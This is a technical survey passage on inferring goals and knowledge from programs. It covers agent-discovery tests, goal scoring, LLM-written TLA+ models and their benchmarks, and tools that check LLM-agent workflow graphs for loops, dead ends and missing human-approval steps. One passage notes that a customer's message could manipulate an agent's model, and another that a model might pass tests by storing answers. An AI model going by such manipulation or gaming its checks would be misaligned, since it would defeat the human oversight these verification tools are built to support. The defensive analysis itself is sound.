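Yu and colleagues distinguish goals to achieve something from goals to maintain something. They recognize a maintenance goal by a transition from a state back to itself. This kind of goal suits the heater's endless loop better than a post-condition does.

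Suppose the `if` statement in the heater program had the comment "heat the room when it is cold". The method would produce a goal with that name even if the flag were inverted. But the goal would be only a phrase, so someone would have to turn it into a formula, such as the requirement that the heater is on at 16 degrees or below, before a model checker could find the error.

The test in step 5 can also mistake leftover code for code that serves a quality. If we delete `r = 0`, the program heats the room exactly as before, so by this method we would conclude that the line serves some quality. The programmer may have wanted to keep old readings private, or the line may be left over from an earlier version.

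Yu and colleagues claim only to capture the "implemented intentions" as the programmers understood them, not to recover what the original stakeholders wanted. They warn that the method works poorly without carefully written comments. They answer the argument by using evidence other than behaviour, and the value of that answer depends on how good the evidence is.

### Would the system adapt?

A model of behaviour shows what a system does in its present environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also considers what the system would do if its actions had different effects, and defines an agent as a system that would then adapt its behaviour. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change its shape for a wider pipe.

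The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter reduces the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and the mouse has time to learn this, it chooses left instead.

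The test uses experiments of this kind:

1. The experimenter changes how one variable behaves, keeps everything else fixed and observes whether the mouse's rule for choosing a side changes. It does so for both the ice and the cheese.
2. The experimenter then removes the later effects of a variable and tries again. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. It still adapts to changes in how it gets the cheese, so the cheese is a goal in its own right.
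3. Finally, the experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice. The adaptation should stop. If it continues, the rule is changing for some other reason.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents choose the best available rule after every change, and that experimenters can make any change they need in a way the agent can learn about.

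Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, so they don't count the thermostat as an agent. But designers who had known about the device would have built a different thermostat, so they do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, when a program learns by trial and error during training and then stops learning, they consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished program.

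The heater program gets the same result as the thermostat. Its goal belongs to a system that includes the programmers, and a tool with only the C code cannot determine what they would have written in other circumstances. Even a tool that could determine this would miss the inverted flag, because the test's diagram marks the room temperature as a goal but does not show whether the designers want a warm room or a cold one. If we infer this from their choices by assuming they always choose the best rule, we again mistake an error for a preference.

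The test is more promising for a program that adapts while it runs. For example, a controller might check whether the room warms up after it switches the heater on, and reverse its commands if the room cools down. An engineer could easily run this controller with several versions of `heater_on()`. If the room warms up under all of them, the goal cannot be merely to switch the heater on when the reading is low. This behaviour fits fewer goals than the behaviour of a fixed rule does, although a controller that cools every room by mistake would still appear to have cold rooms as its goal.

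Such experiments need a more detailed environment model than questions about knowledge do. In one of our two heater models the temperature jumps freely, and in the other it moves by at most one degree, whether or not the heater is on. Because the heater has no effect on the room in either model, it cannot show a goal about the room's temperature.

The results also depend on which variables the model contains. If the designers care about the occupants' comfort but the model has no variable for it, the test will identify the temperature as the goal instead. The test also cannot separate agents that share a goal. In one example, a robot helps a person get what that person wants, and the test treats the two as a single agent.

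### Goals as useful descriptions

The argument about the inverted flag assumes that the heater has a correct goal, which a method can find or miss. Another view, associated with the AI pioneer John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that attributing a goal to a machine is a way of describing it, and is justified if the description is useful. In 1979 McCarthy argued that we may attribute beliefs even to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. He added that attributing beliefs is easiest with machines whose structure we know and most useful with those we understand poorly. Dennett's criterion, as MacDermott and colleagues summarize it, is whether the attribution helps predict what the system will do.

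If they are right, it is not a problem that several goals fit the heater, because we can use whichever description predicts its behaviour most conveniently. We can then describe the heater with the inverted flag as trying to move the temperature away from 18 degrees. But this accepts the conclusion of the argument. If we choose a description because it matches the behaviour, we cannot also use it to judge that behaviour, so the standard for judging it has to come from the people who wanted the heater.

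The descriptive view also gives us little reason to attribute goals to a ten-line program, because its transition system already predicts the command that follows each reading. A goal might be more useful for describing a program with 100,000 lines, whose transitions nobody can follow in detail.

### Scoring a candidate goal

MacDermott and colleagues quantify Dennett's criterion. The user specifies a decision, such as whether to switch the heater on, and a candidate utility function. The method computes how an agent with that utility function would behave at every level of competence, from choosing at random to always choosing the best action. For a single decision, the probability of an action d is proportional to exp(β·U(d)), where U(d) is the average utility that d leads to. The agent chooses at random when β is 0, chooses the best action more often as β increases, and prefers the worst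 action when β is negative.

The score measures how much better this family of agents predicts the actual choices than random guessing does:

score = max over β of E[log p_β(d) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of possible actions, p_β(d) is the probability that the model assigns to the action the system actually takes, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. If a mouse with two possible actions moves towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model assigns that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

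We can apply the same calculation to the heater. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at 10 or 25 degrees, and that it warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if not. The candidate utility is +1 if the temperature moves towards 18 degrees and −1 if it moves away.

| Controller | Score | Score with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heater disobeys one command in five | 0.19 | 0.19 |
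| Switches at random | 0 | 0 |
| Flag inverted | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The controller with the inverted flag scores as high as the correct one because its behaviour is also perfectly predictable from the candidate goal, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for any behaviour that does worse than chance, as in the last column. The negative score reveals the mistake only because we supplied the goal ourselves. A tool that searches for the highest-scoring utility function can select "away from 18 degrees" and give the faulty heater 0.69 again.

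The method can search over utility functions in this way, but one of its experiments shows how the search can go wrong. In a grid of 40 squares with a cliff, a wind and a rewarded goal region, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region in steps from one square to a longer strip and examined the optimal behaviour each time. The score for the true reward fell as the goal became easier to reach, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The search still found high scores, because the optimal behaviour was to head for the nearest goal squares, which fitted a narrower goal better than the true one.

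The score also cannot distinguish means from ends. If the heater affects people's comfort only through the temperature, the best goal about temperature scores at least as high as the best goal about comfort.

The user has to choose the variables carefully, because any program without random choices gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters, so two almost identical programs can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that Kenton and colleagues' experiments might help separate true goals from those that only happen to fit.

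They also expect that studying a system's inner workings could have advantages over measuring its behaviour, although they consider this research still at an early stage for neural networks. A C program's source code shows its inner workings. The heater's code includes the threshold 18, but does not show whether 18 degrees is the temperature somebody wanted.

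## Models written from source code by large language models

Tools such as AX and SLAM recover a program's control flow automatically, but people still have to describe the program's environment and, with AX, decide which details matter. Large language models (LLMs) might take over some of this work, because they can use names and comments that a parser ignores. In the heater program, for example, only a comment gives the size of the sensor's error, and an LLM could include that error in the environment model.

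Several research groups have tested this idea with TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables, their initial values and a set of indivisible steps called actions. The TLA+ model checker, TLC, works on a finite version of the system.

The heater's sensor reading might look like this in TLA+:

```
Read == /\ pc = "read"
        /\ r' \in {t - 1, t, t + 1}
        /\ pc' = "compare"
        /\ UNCHANGED <<t, low, on>>
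```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and r′ is the value of r after the step. The second line comes from the comment about the sensor. An LLM also has to choose the variables and decide where one step ends and the next begins.

### Eleven real systems and four tests

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which LLMs write TLA+ models of eleven pieces of real software. Four come from Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust: three kinds of lock and a ring buffer (a fixed-size queue). Another four are parts of distributed systems. Two of these are the Etcd and Redis implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement. The other two are Xline's replication protocol, CURP, and ZooKeeper's leader election procedure, which is the largest program in the set at 5,360 lines of Java. The compiler PGo generated the code of the remaining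 three.

The benchmark applies four tests in turn.

1. Syntax: the TLA+ parser has to accept the model.
2. Execution: TLC has to run the model without errors.
3. Conformance: people add logging statements to the real system and run it, and the model has to allow the steps in the log. This method is known as trace validation.
4. Invariants: TLC checks the model against requirements that experts have written, for example that at most one thread holds a lock. An LLM first rewrites each requirement in the model's own vocabulary.

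A model has to pass the first two tests to reach the others.

The benchmark's designers make some of the modelling decisions for the LLM. For Etcd's Raft, the prompt requires elections, copying of the log between servers, and delayed and lost messages. It excludes snapshots and membership changes, and specifies a configuration with two or three servers. This settles the scope, the size and part of the environment, which the Remote Agent's modellers had to settle by hand. The LLM still chooses the variables, data structures and steps. Adding Etcd's Raft to the benchmark took one of the developers four days, most of which went on the logging.

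Choosing the model's steps requires some understanding of the code. A thread acquiring a spinlock retries until the lock is free. One generated model tests whether the lock is free and takes it in a single action, which is correct because the Rust code does both in one atomic machine operation. Combining a test with the step after it would have been a mistake in a model of the Remote Agent's daemon, because it would have hidden the error, which occurred between a test and a wait.

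A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on agreement or leader election. It also questions whether engineers should bother adding logging to their systems if the LLMs then fail to model them.

### Scores of the 2025 language models

Cheng and colleagues tried four LLMs with three methods. In the first, the prompt contained the source code. In the second, a tool called Specula had the LLM translate the code statement by statement and then reassembled the control flow. In the third, the LLM received only logs, and none of the resulting models passed the execution test. Each combination of LLM and method had five attempts, and the best one counted. The LLM could use error messages to correct its model up to three times.

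The table gives the conformance scores for statement-by-statement translation, in per cent. A dash means that the model failed an earlier test.

| System | Lines of code | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterinas spinlock | 213 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Asterinas mutex | 186 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Asterinas reader-writer lock | 395 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
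| Asterinas ring buffer | 615 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Etcd Raft | 2,159 | 15 | – | – | – |
| Redis Raft | 2,394 | 9 | – | – | 0 |
| Xline CURP | 4,064 | 50 | – | 67 | – |
| PGo queue | 175 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGo lock server | 281 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| PGo Raft store | 3,163 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

With the plain prompt, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a model of Etcd's Raft that reached the conformance test, where it scored 8 per cent.

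Size cannot be the only obstacle, since all four LLMs scored zero on the queue generated by PGo, which is shorter than the spinlock. Cheng and colleagues point out that PGo's code is repetitive and that many of its variables have meaningless names, which give an LLM few clues. This is consistent with the idea that LLMs rely on names, but the benchmark has no version of the same queue with meaningful names for comparison.

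All four models of the queue also satisfied every invariant, so a model can meet all the experts' requirements without matching any of the program's logged actions. The invariants that failed were mostly about progress. The LLMs' models violated 8.3 per cent of the requirements that something bad never happens, but 41.9 per cent of those that something good eventually happens. Proving progress requires fairness assumptions, such as that a thread which can always take its next step eventually does, and the LLMs often made these too broad or too narrow.

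Even imperfect models had some use. Cheng and colleagues report that the generated models reproduced known bugs in earlier versions of five systems.

### The textbook protocol instead of the program

In an article for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the benchmark's team describes asking Claude for a model of Etcd's Raft. The model passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and reflected very little of Etcd's code.

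The article, from May 2026, gives newer results for eleven LLMs. They averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants, and their syntax was nearly perfect. These two averages come from this article, not the 2025 paper, although later work quotes them as findings of SysMoBench. Scores varied widely. On invariants, the weakest LLM scored 16 per cent and Gemini 3.1 scored 81. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on the locks but scored only 25 per cent overall on each of Redis Raft and CURP.

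For example, a model of ZooKeeper's leader election has two errors. A real server keeps one vote from each of its peers, so a new vote overwrites the old one. The model keeps both votes in a set, which leads to states the real server never enters. The second error is in how the model handles election rounds. When a real server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. In the model, a server can process a message only if the message's round is no later than the server's own, so the server can never move to a later round in this way, although this happens in every real election.

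The first error adds behaviours and the second removes some, so the model neither over-approximates nor under-approximates the program. Passes and counterexamples from TLC are therefore both unreliable.

Textbook modelling is especially harmful when the purpose is to find bugs. If we give an LLM the heater program with the inverted flag and it writes the usual thermostat model, that model satisfies every sensible requirement even though the program heats warm rooms. Comparing the model with a log of the real heater would reveal the mismatch.

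It is hard to measure how much of this is memory. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave LLMs English descriptions of 111 systems, not source code, and then repeated the test with random names in place of the original identifiers. The share of correct models from Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28 to 18 per cent, but this isn't clear evidence of memorization, because the grading required exact names that most descriptions never mentioned. When Bisharat and colleagues compared behaviour instead, the share fell by only about 3 points for Opus 4.8 and not at all for GPT-5. But the renamed descriptions still contain ordinary words such as "barrier", so an LLM could still recognize a familiar protocol. The results therefore don't contradict the team's complaint about Raft.

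### What recorded runs can establish

Newer editions of the benchmark cut each log into windows, each containing an action and the states before and after it. TLC tests whether the model's action can lead from the first state to the second. An early mistake therefore no longer prevents TLC from testing the rest of the log, and the results show which action is wrong.

Passing this test does not make a model an over-approximation, because a log contains only the steps that the program did take. Suppose engineers record the heater for a week next to an accurate thermometer, and the sensor happens never to read too low. Three different models pass:

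| Readings the model allows | Allows every recorded step | Is an over-approximation | What the controller knows at the end of a cycle with `low` = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t or t + 1 | yes | no | t ≤ 17 |
| t − 1, t or t + 1 | yes | yes | t ≤ 18 |
| any whole number | yes | yes | nothing beyond 5 to 30 |

All three models fit the log, but each implies something different about what the controller knows. A longer recording might include a low reading and rule out the first model, but no recording can rule out the last one, because this kind of test never rejects a model for allowing too much.

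A stricter test requires the model to allow the recorded next state and no other. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, tried both tests on a deliberately loose model of the Asterinas spinlock, in which a free lock can go to any thread, even one that didn't ask for it. The loose model passed the ordinary test on all 28 windows but the strict test on only 11. The strict test works for the spinlock because each window has only one correct outcome. It would reject the correct model of the heater, since a room at 18 degrees can produce three readings.

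In practice, the recorded logs may also miss some actions. In one run of the benchmark, an action of the reader-writer lock had no windows because the recorded program never executed the relevant code. The recorded logs also leave out some of the program's state. The team represents a Raft server's log of commands by only its length and the number attached to its last entry, so the test cannot detect an error that depends on an entry in the middle.

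Somebody also has to decide what the model's actions correspond to in the program. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a TLA+ model of the spinlock in which `AcquireLock` means that a thread starts requesting the lock. A coding agent ran the benchmark's official conformance test on the model and matched `AcquireLock` with the log entries for such requests, and the model passed all 19 windows. If `AcquireLock` has to mean that the thread obtains the lock, the action is wrong because it leaves the owner unchanged. Dubray considers neither score mistaken, since they measure different things.

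Bisharat and colleagues use TLC to check that every behaviour of the generated model is also a behaviour of a reference model, and then to check the reverse. The reverse check could establish that a generated model over-approximates the reference, at least for the finite instance TLC explores. But people wrote the reference model by hand, and most real programs don't have one.

### Repairing models, and writing them in JavaScript

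An LLM can use failed windows to see exactly where its model departs from the program, then try again. Dubray tested this while investigating whether LLMs write better models in JavaScript, which is far more common in their training data than TLA+. His JavaScript models follow SAM, a programming pattern he designed with TLA+ in mind. Four Claude models each wrote one module for the spinlock, and he replayed 28 windows from an instrumented Asterinas kernel.

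| Windows passed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, out of 28 | 25 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| First attempt, out of the 22 in which the lock changes | 19 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| After one repair, out of 28 | 28 | 28 | 17 | 6 |

A module that does nothing scores 6, because the lock stays the same in six windows. Haiku's module got this score because it never left its initial state, yet it passed the syntax, execution and invariant tests, as did the other three modules. Sonnet's repair was only partial, partly because of bad luck, since Sonnet reached 28 in both later attempts.

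A failed window also needs interpretation, as Fable 5's failures show. Its module releases the lock only if an extra variable, defined by the module itself, records that the thread holds it. Each window sets only the two observed facts, whether the lock is taken and by whom, so the extra variable had the wrong value and the module did not release the lock. When the module runs from its initial state, it releases the lock correctly. The 11 failed releases therefore show only that the test could not start this behaviour from the recorded state, not that the model lacked it.

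An LLM could also pass after a repair by storing the right answer for each failed window. Dubray tried the repaired modules on ten combinations that were not in the log, and all passed. This is weak evidence on its own because all ten use the same lock. He also read the code and found no stored answers.

At first, all four JavaScript modules ran, but only one of the four TLA+ models did. Two of the three TLA+ failures came from a way of writing "no owner" that TLC cannot evaluate, and the third came from the benchmark's own software. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt removed the difference between the languages.

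The form of the model mattered more than the language. When Dubray asked for a single function from the current state to the next, using only the two observed facts, every LLM's JavaScript passed all the windows in each of five attempts. TLA+ models with the same two variables did equally well when the prompt explained what each action does. The SAM pattern had required more structure, and the LLMs made their mistakes in that additional structure.

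Even in this simple form, none of 20 generated JavaScript models of Etcd's Raft passed every test, although a hand-written one passed all 97 recorded windows. One round of repair fixed six of the generated models. The difficulty was now in understanding the protocol rather than writing down its steps, which agrees with the earlier scores for Raft. All four LLMs came from one company, and Dubray asks for an independent replication because he wrote the prompts, chose the scenarios and invented the pattern. Unlike TLC, his tools cannot check that something eventually happens.

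According to the SIGOPS article, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex can read a whole repository, decide what to model and run the tools themselves. The team has developed Specula into such an agent and reports full scores for conformance and invariants on all current tasks. That would be a large improvement on the 15 per cent for Etcd's Raft in 2025. However, the team also built the benchmark, and a full score means that the models allow the recorded steps and satisfy the supplied invariants, which doesn't make them over-approximations.

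### Small Python programs, rewritten first

*Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Model-Bench, a benchmark of 400 short Python programs, and finds that the form of the source code matters.

The programs come from three collections of coding exercises with 683 programs in total. Chen and colleagues removed programs that import anything other than type annotations and basic mathematics. They had an LLM rewrite those that used recursion, classes, list comprehensions and several other features. They also removed programs that still didn't fit after rewriting, had complicated data types, failed to run or could not be processed by a later conversion tool. These steps eliminated much of what makes Python hard to model before the test began. The programs also take an input, compute a result and stop, so they need no model of a network or a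 sensor.

The benchmark has two measures. Runnable@3 is the share of programs for which at least one of three generated models passes TLC, including the assertions taken from the exercise. Similarity is the share of states in a reference model that also occur in the generated model, so extra states in the generated model do not lower the score. GPT-4o drafted the reference models, and three programmers spent two months checking and correcting them.

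Chen and colleagues then lowered each program to a state machine before giving it to the LLM. An ordinary program does the conversion, without any LLM. It splits the code into blocks without jumps, numbers them and adds a variable for the current block. A loop that counts to n would become something like this:

```python
pc = 0
while pc != 3:
    if pc == 0: i = 0; pc = 1
    elif pc == 1: pc = 2 if i < n else 3
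    elif pc == 2: i = i + 1; pc = 1
```

Each block corresponds to one TLA+ action. The table gives results in per cent, with two worked examples in every prompt.

| LLM | Runnable@3, original code | Runnable@3, state machine | Similarity, original code | Similarity, state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.25 | 56.00 | 49.55 | 68.54 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 57.75 | 52.25 | 46.17 | 61.55 |
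| Qwen3-14B | 49.25 | 44.25 | 43.60 | 57.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.50 | 41.25 | 30.15 | 52.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.00 | 31.50 | 22.84 | 50.19 |
| Average of all eight LLMs | 40.81 | 37.84 | 33.86 | 54.20 |

On average, using state machines resulted in fewer models that ran, but the models were much closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues write that runnability fell for every LLM, but their table shows that it rose for some of the weaker LLMs. They also give 49.55 per cent as the best similarity for original code, but the average in the table implies about 52 per cent for another LLM, Qwen3-32B.

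They suggest that the longer code made the LLMs overlook more details, and that an LLM is less likely to replace a state machine with a program of its own. The second explanation would account for both changes, since inventing a simpler program is one way to pass TLC. But similarity is measured only for models that pass TLC, so the two columns describe different sets of programs, and some of the gain in similarity could come from harder programs being excluded.

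Many of the remaining errors come from differences between Python and TLA+. For example, Python numbers list items from 0 and TLA+ numbers them from 1, but the LLMs kept using index 0 in TLA+ despite a warning in the prompt. The LLMs had the most trouble with programs that had nested loops and many variables, which weren't necessarily solutions to the harder exercises.

All eight LLMs date from 2024 to May 2025, so the absolute scores are a weak guide to how current ones would perform. The conversion is the more lasting part of the work. It uses a tool instead of the LLM to recover the control flow exactly, much as AX did for C.

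### Knowledge and goals in generated models

The models in these studies describe only behaviour and have no operators for knowledge, belief or goals. The invariants in SysMoBench come closest to goals, but experts write them, and the prompt for Etcd's Raft forbids the LLM from defining any. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an LLM can work out from the code what a program is for.

Knowledge is easier to extract than goals, because it requires only the reachable states and a choice of local state, meaning what each agent can see. The TLA+ model of the spinlock records whether the lock is taken and whether each thread is idle, waiting or holding the lock. If a thread can see only its own status, a thread that holds the lock knows that no other thread does, but a waiting thread doesn't know whether the lock is still taken, because the holder may have just released it. TLA+ has no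 construct for specifying what a thread can see, and the model keeps the status of all threads in one variable, so a person or an LLM would have to specify which part each thread sees.

The answers would then depend on errors that current tests can miss. Dubray altered a correct JavaScript model of the spinlock so that releasing the lock has no effect, and the model still satisfied all three expert invariants he used. In a TLA+ model with that fault, a waiting thread would know that the lock is taken, because the lock never becomes free, but the real thread does not know this.

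## Workflow graphs extracted from the code of language-model agents

Many current agents are Python programs that call a large language model at several points and use its replies to decide what to do next. Developers often describe these agents as graphs, using a framework such as LangGraph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a web search or a request for a person's approval, and the edges show which step can follow which. Such a graph is close to a transition system, and several tools published in 2026 extract the graph from the code automatically.

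### A loop with no way out

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, use the example of an agent that researches a question, analyses the results and verifies the analysis. Slightly rewritten and with an entry point added, the code looks like this:

```python
workflow = StateGraph(State)
for step in (research, analyze, verify):
    workflow.add_node(step)    # the node takes the function's name
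workflow.add_edge(START, "research")
workflow.add_edge("research", "analyze")
workflow.add_edge("analyze", "verify")
workflow.add_edge("verify", "analyze")
app = workflow.compile()
```

The developer has forgotten an edge from `verify` to the end, so the agent always goes back to `analyze`. Each step is correct on its own, and LangGraph compiles the graph without an error or warning. A tool can find the mistake as follows.

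1. It lets Python run these lines but does not start the agent. The resulting object contains the nodes and the edges.
2. It copies them into its own format.
3. It follows the edges from the start and reaches `research`, `analyze` and `verify`, but never the end. The last two steps can reach each other, and no edge leaves the pair.

In CTL terms, EF(*end*) is false at the start.

An extractor for C has to infer the graph's edges from the meaning of each statement. LangGraph needs an explicit list of steps and edges to run the agent, so the program must build that list before the first model call, and an extractor can read the edges from it. Livingstone's models were easy to translate for much the same reason.

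The task is harder for a tool that reads only the program text, because a general analyser treats `add_edge` as an ordinary function call. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote rules for 143 constructs from five frameworks, such as the marker that turns a Python function into a tool. Their analyser failed on one of 60 sampled projects, while an older extractor, Agentic Radar, failed on 29.

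Chen and colleagues link their example to an incident in which a loop of agents ran up a $47,000 bill for model calls, although their source is a blog post. LangGraph has a recursion limit that stops a run after a set number of steps, so a real run with a working limit would end in an error without producing an answer.

Suppose the developer adds an edge from `verify` to the end and lets the model's verdict choose between the two edges. The end is now reachable, but the model might reject every analysis. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output. Their tool searches source code for loops that can repeat costly steps without a fixed limit. It reported 74 in 6,549 projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 by reading the code. "Confirmed" means that nothing in the code reliably stops the loop, whether or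 not it has ever run out of control.

The limit may also be in code that the tool does not analyze. *λ_A* (2026), which describes a formal language for composing agents, found six ways of ending a run in 663 agent configurations from GitHub. Some were in the framework's own Python code, so a tool that read only the configuration would raise a false alarm.

### Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, March 2026) presents a tool that extracts graphs from the code of agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The frameworks describe agents differently, with CrewAI using a list of tasks, AutoGen an order of speakers and ADK a tree of nested agents. The tool converts all of them into one kind of graph, in which each node has a type, such as model call, tool, router (a node that selects the next step) or human.

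It then makes six structural checks:

1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every reachable step can lead to an exit.
3. Every step except an exit has an outgoing edge.
4. All edges that leave a router are conditional.
5. The graph contains a human step. An optional, stricter version requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.
6. Every tool node declares its tools.

The research agent fails the second check. An email agent fails the third because it drafts replies to normal messages but has no edge from drafting to sending. Agentproof prints the path to the step where the email agent gets stuck.

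Users can also write policies about the order of events, in a small language with seven forms. For example, `tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review` requires a review after each draft. Agentproof compiles this into an automaton with three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated. It then searches all combinations of a graph node and an automaton state that can occur together. Three paths through an email agent give these results:

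| Path | Automaton after each step | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| draft, review, send | waiting, idle, idle | no |
| draft, draft again | waiting, violated | yes |
| draft, send, end | waiting, waiting, waiting | no |

The last row is probably not what the user wanted. By the paper's definition, the review only has to come before the next draft, so an agent that sends one unreviewed email and stops does not violate the policy. Another of the paper's policies, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after deployment, but most people would want it before. The language has no operators for the past. The stricter version of the fifth check works better here because, with `send_email` as the sensitive tool, it requires a human step on every path to sending.

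Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with typical mistakes included. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one an unreachable exit, one a router with the wrong kind of edges, and one a tool node without tools. Ten had no human step, though some were for low-risk tasks that may not need one. The test shows that the checks work, but it doesn't measure how common the defects are in practice. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

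A hand-written Promela model of the email agent would take about 60 lines, while Agentproof produces its own model with a single function call. But the extraction relies on guesses. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify `manager_approval` as a model call and presumably `humanize_text` as a human check. Agentproof otherwise extracted every node and edge correctly in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks' objects.

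### Apsis and what the shape of a graph leaves out

Chen and colleagues' tool, Apsis, also records facts that the graph's nodes and edges do not show. For example, two steps that run in parallel might each write a summary to a shared variable, `summaries`. The developer can give the variable a reducer, a rule for merging such writes, such as joining the lists. The nodes and edges are the same with or without a reducer, but without one, the second summary may overwrite the first, or the run may crash.

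Apsis stores the reducer as a label on the variable. Other labels record whether a step needs a particular input and what role an agent has. The graph and its labels form Apsis's intermediate representation, a common format for the six frameworks it supports. Twelve detectors search this representation for known kinds of bug. One reports a shared variable if it keeps only the last value and two concurrent steps write to it. This detector found the bug in an example workflow that NVIDIA publishes for developers, and the maintainers added a reducer.

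The paper's definition of "concurrent" is approximate. It counts two steps as concurrent if neither can reach the other. Two alternatives after a router meet this definition even though only one of them may run, so the detector can raise a false alarm. Two parallel steps inside a loop don't meet it, because each can reach the other in the next round, so the detector can also miss a lost summary.

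To find out which bugs occur in practice, Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs. By their count, about a quarter are visible in the shape of the graph, and the rest depend on how steps and shared variables behave. The study excluded poor answers from the model and bugs that do not appear in the workflow's static description.

They then chose 135 bugs they could reproduce and tested each tool on both the faulty workflow and its corrected version.

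| Method | Share of reports that were right | Share of bugs found | False alarms on corrected workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apsis | 91% | 84% | 8% |
| CodeQL | 71% | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read exported graphs | 74% | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 57% | 88% | 67% |

The frameworks' own validators found none of the bugs. Apsis is clearly better than the alternatives, but the 91 per cent figure depends on a test set in which half the workflows are faulty. If one workflow in ten had a bug, only about 54 per cent of its reports would be correct at the same error rates. Chen and colleagues also designed the detectors from 31 reports in the same collection, so the test is not fully independent.

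Apsis still found half of the bugs when it used only the detectors that rely on the graph's shape, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that three quarters of bugs can't be detected from the shape. The benchmark may contain a different mix of bugs from the full collection. The test also counts a bug as found when any detector flags the faulty workflow, even a detector meant for a different kind of bug. The shape alone was enough in 78 per cent of cases where agents exceed their role or ask for human approval at the wrong moment, the category that Chen and colleagues call the most purely behavioural.

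The strongest evidence for Apsis comes from more than 40 open-source projects outside the benchmark, where it found 36 previously unknown bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In LangChain, for example, a router could crash the program by returning the label "model" when it was not in the default list of permitted next steps. The paper does not report how many false alarms Apsis raised in these projects.

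Agentproof already checked the logic of such workflows before they run, for LangGraph and AutoGen among others. Chen and colleagues write that they know of no existing tool that does this, and they neither cite Agentproof nor compare Apsis with it. Apsis adds the behavioural labels and a test on bugs that other people had reported.

### Model calls as unconstrained steps

None of these graphs describes how the model produces its reply. Where the next step depends on the reply, the extracted graph allows every possible next step. The model call is thus like the heater's sensor, whose stub can return any integer.

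Consider an agent that handles refund requests:

| Step | Who or what carries it out | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| `classify` | language model | `approve`, `reject` |
| `approve` | person | `refund`, `reject` |
| `refund` | payment tool | end |
| `reject` | email tool | end |

The graph is enough to prove that the agent never reaches the refund step without first asking a person, whatever the model replies, even if a customer's message manipulates the model. Xavier and colleagues prove more generally that if no path through the graph violates one of their policies, no run does either, because the graph is an over-approximation.

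The graph does not prove that the agent issues a refund only after the person approves it. The step after `approve` may depend on one line of Python, such as `return "refund" if state["approved"] else "reject"`, but both tools assume that either step can follow. Because that line is ordinary code, a tool like SLAM could add the predicate "approved" and rule out a refund after a refusal.

For `classify` there is no such line to analyse. Suppose the shop wants to refund only customers whose goods are faulty. In the graph, the model can send any customer's request to `approve`. By the definition for interpreted systems, the agent at the refund step therefore knows that it has asked a person, but not that the goods are faulty. The first result also holds for the real agent, but the second may not, because a very reliable model might send only requests about faulty goods to `approve`.

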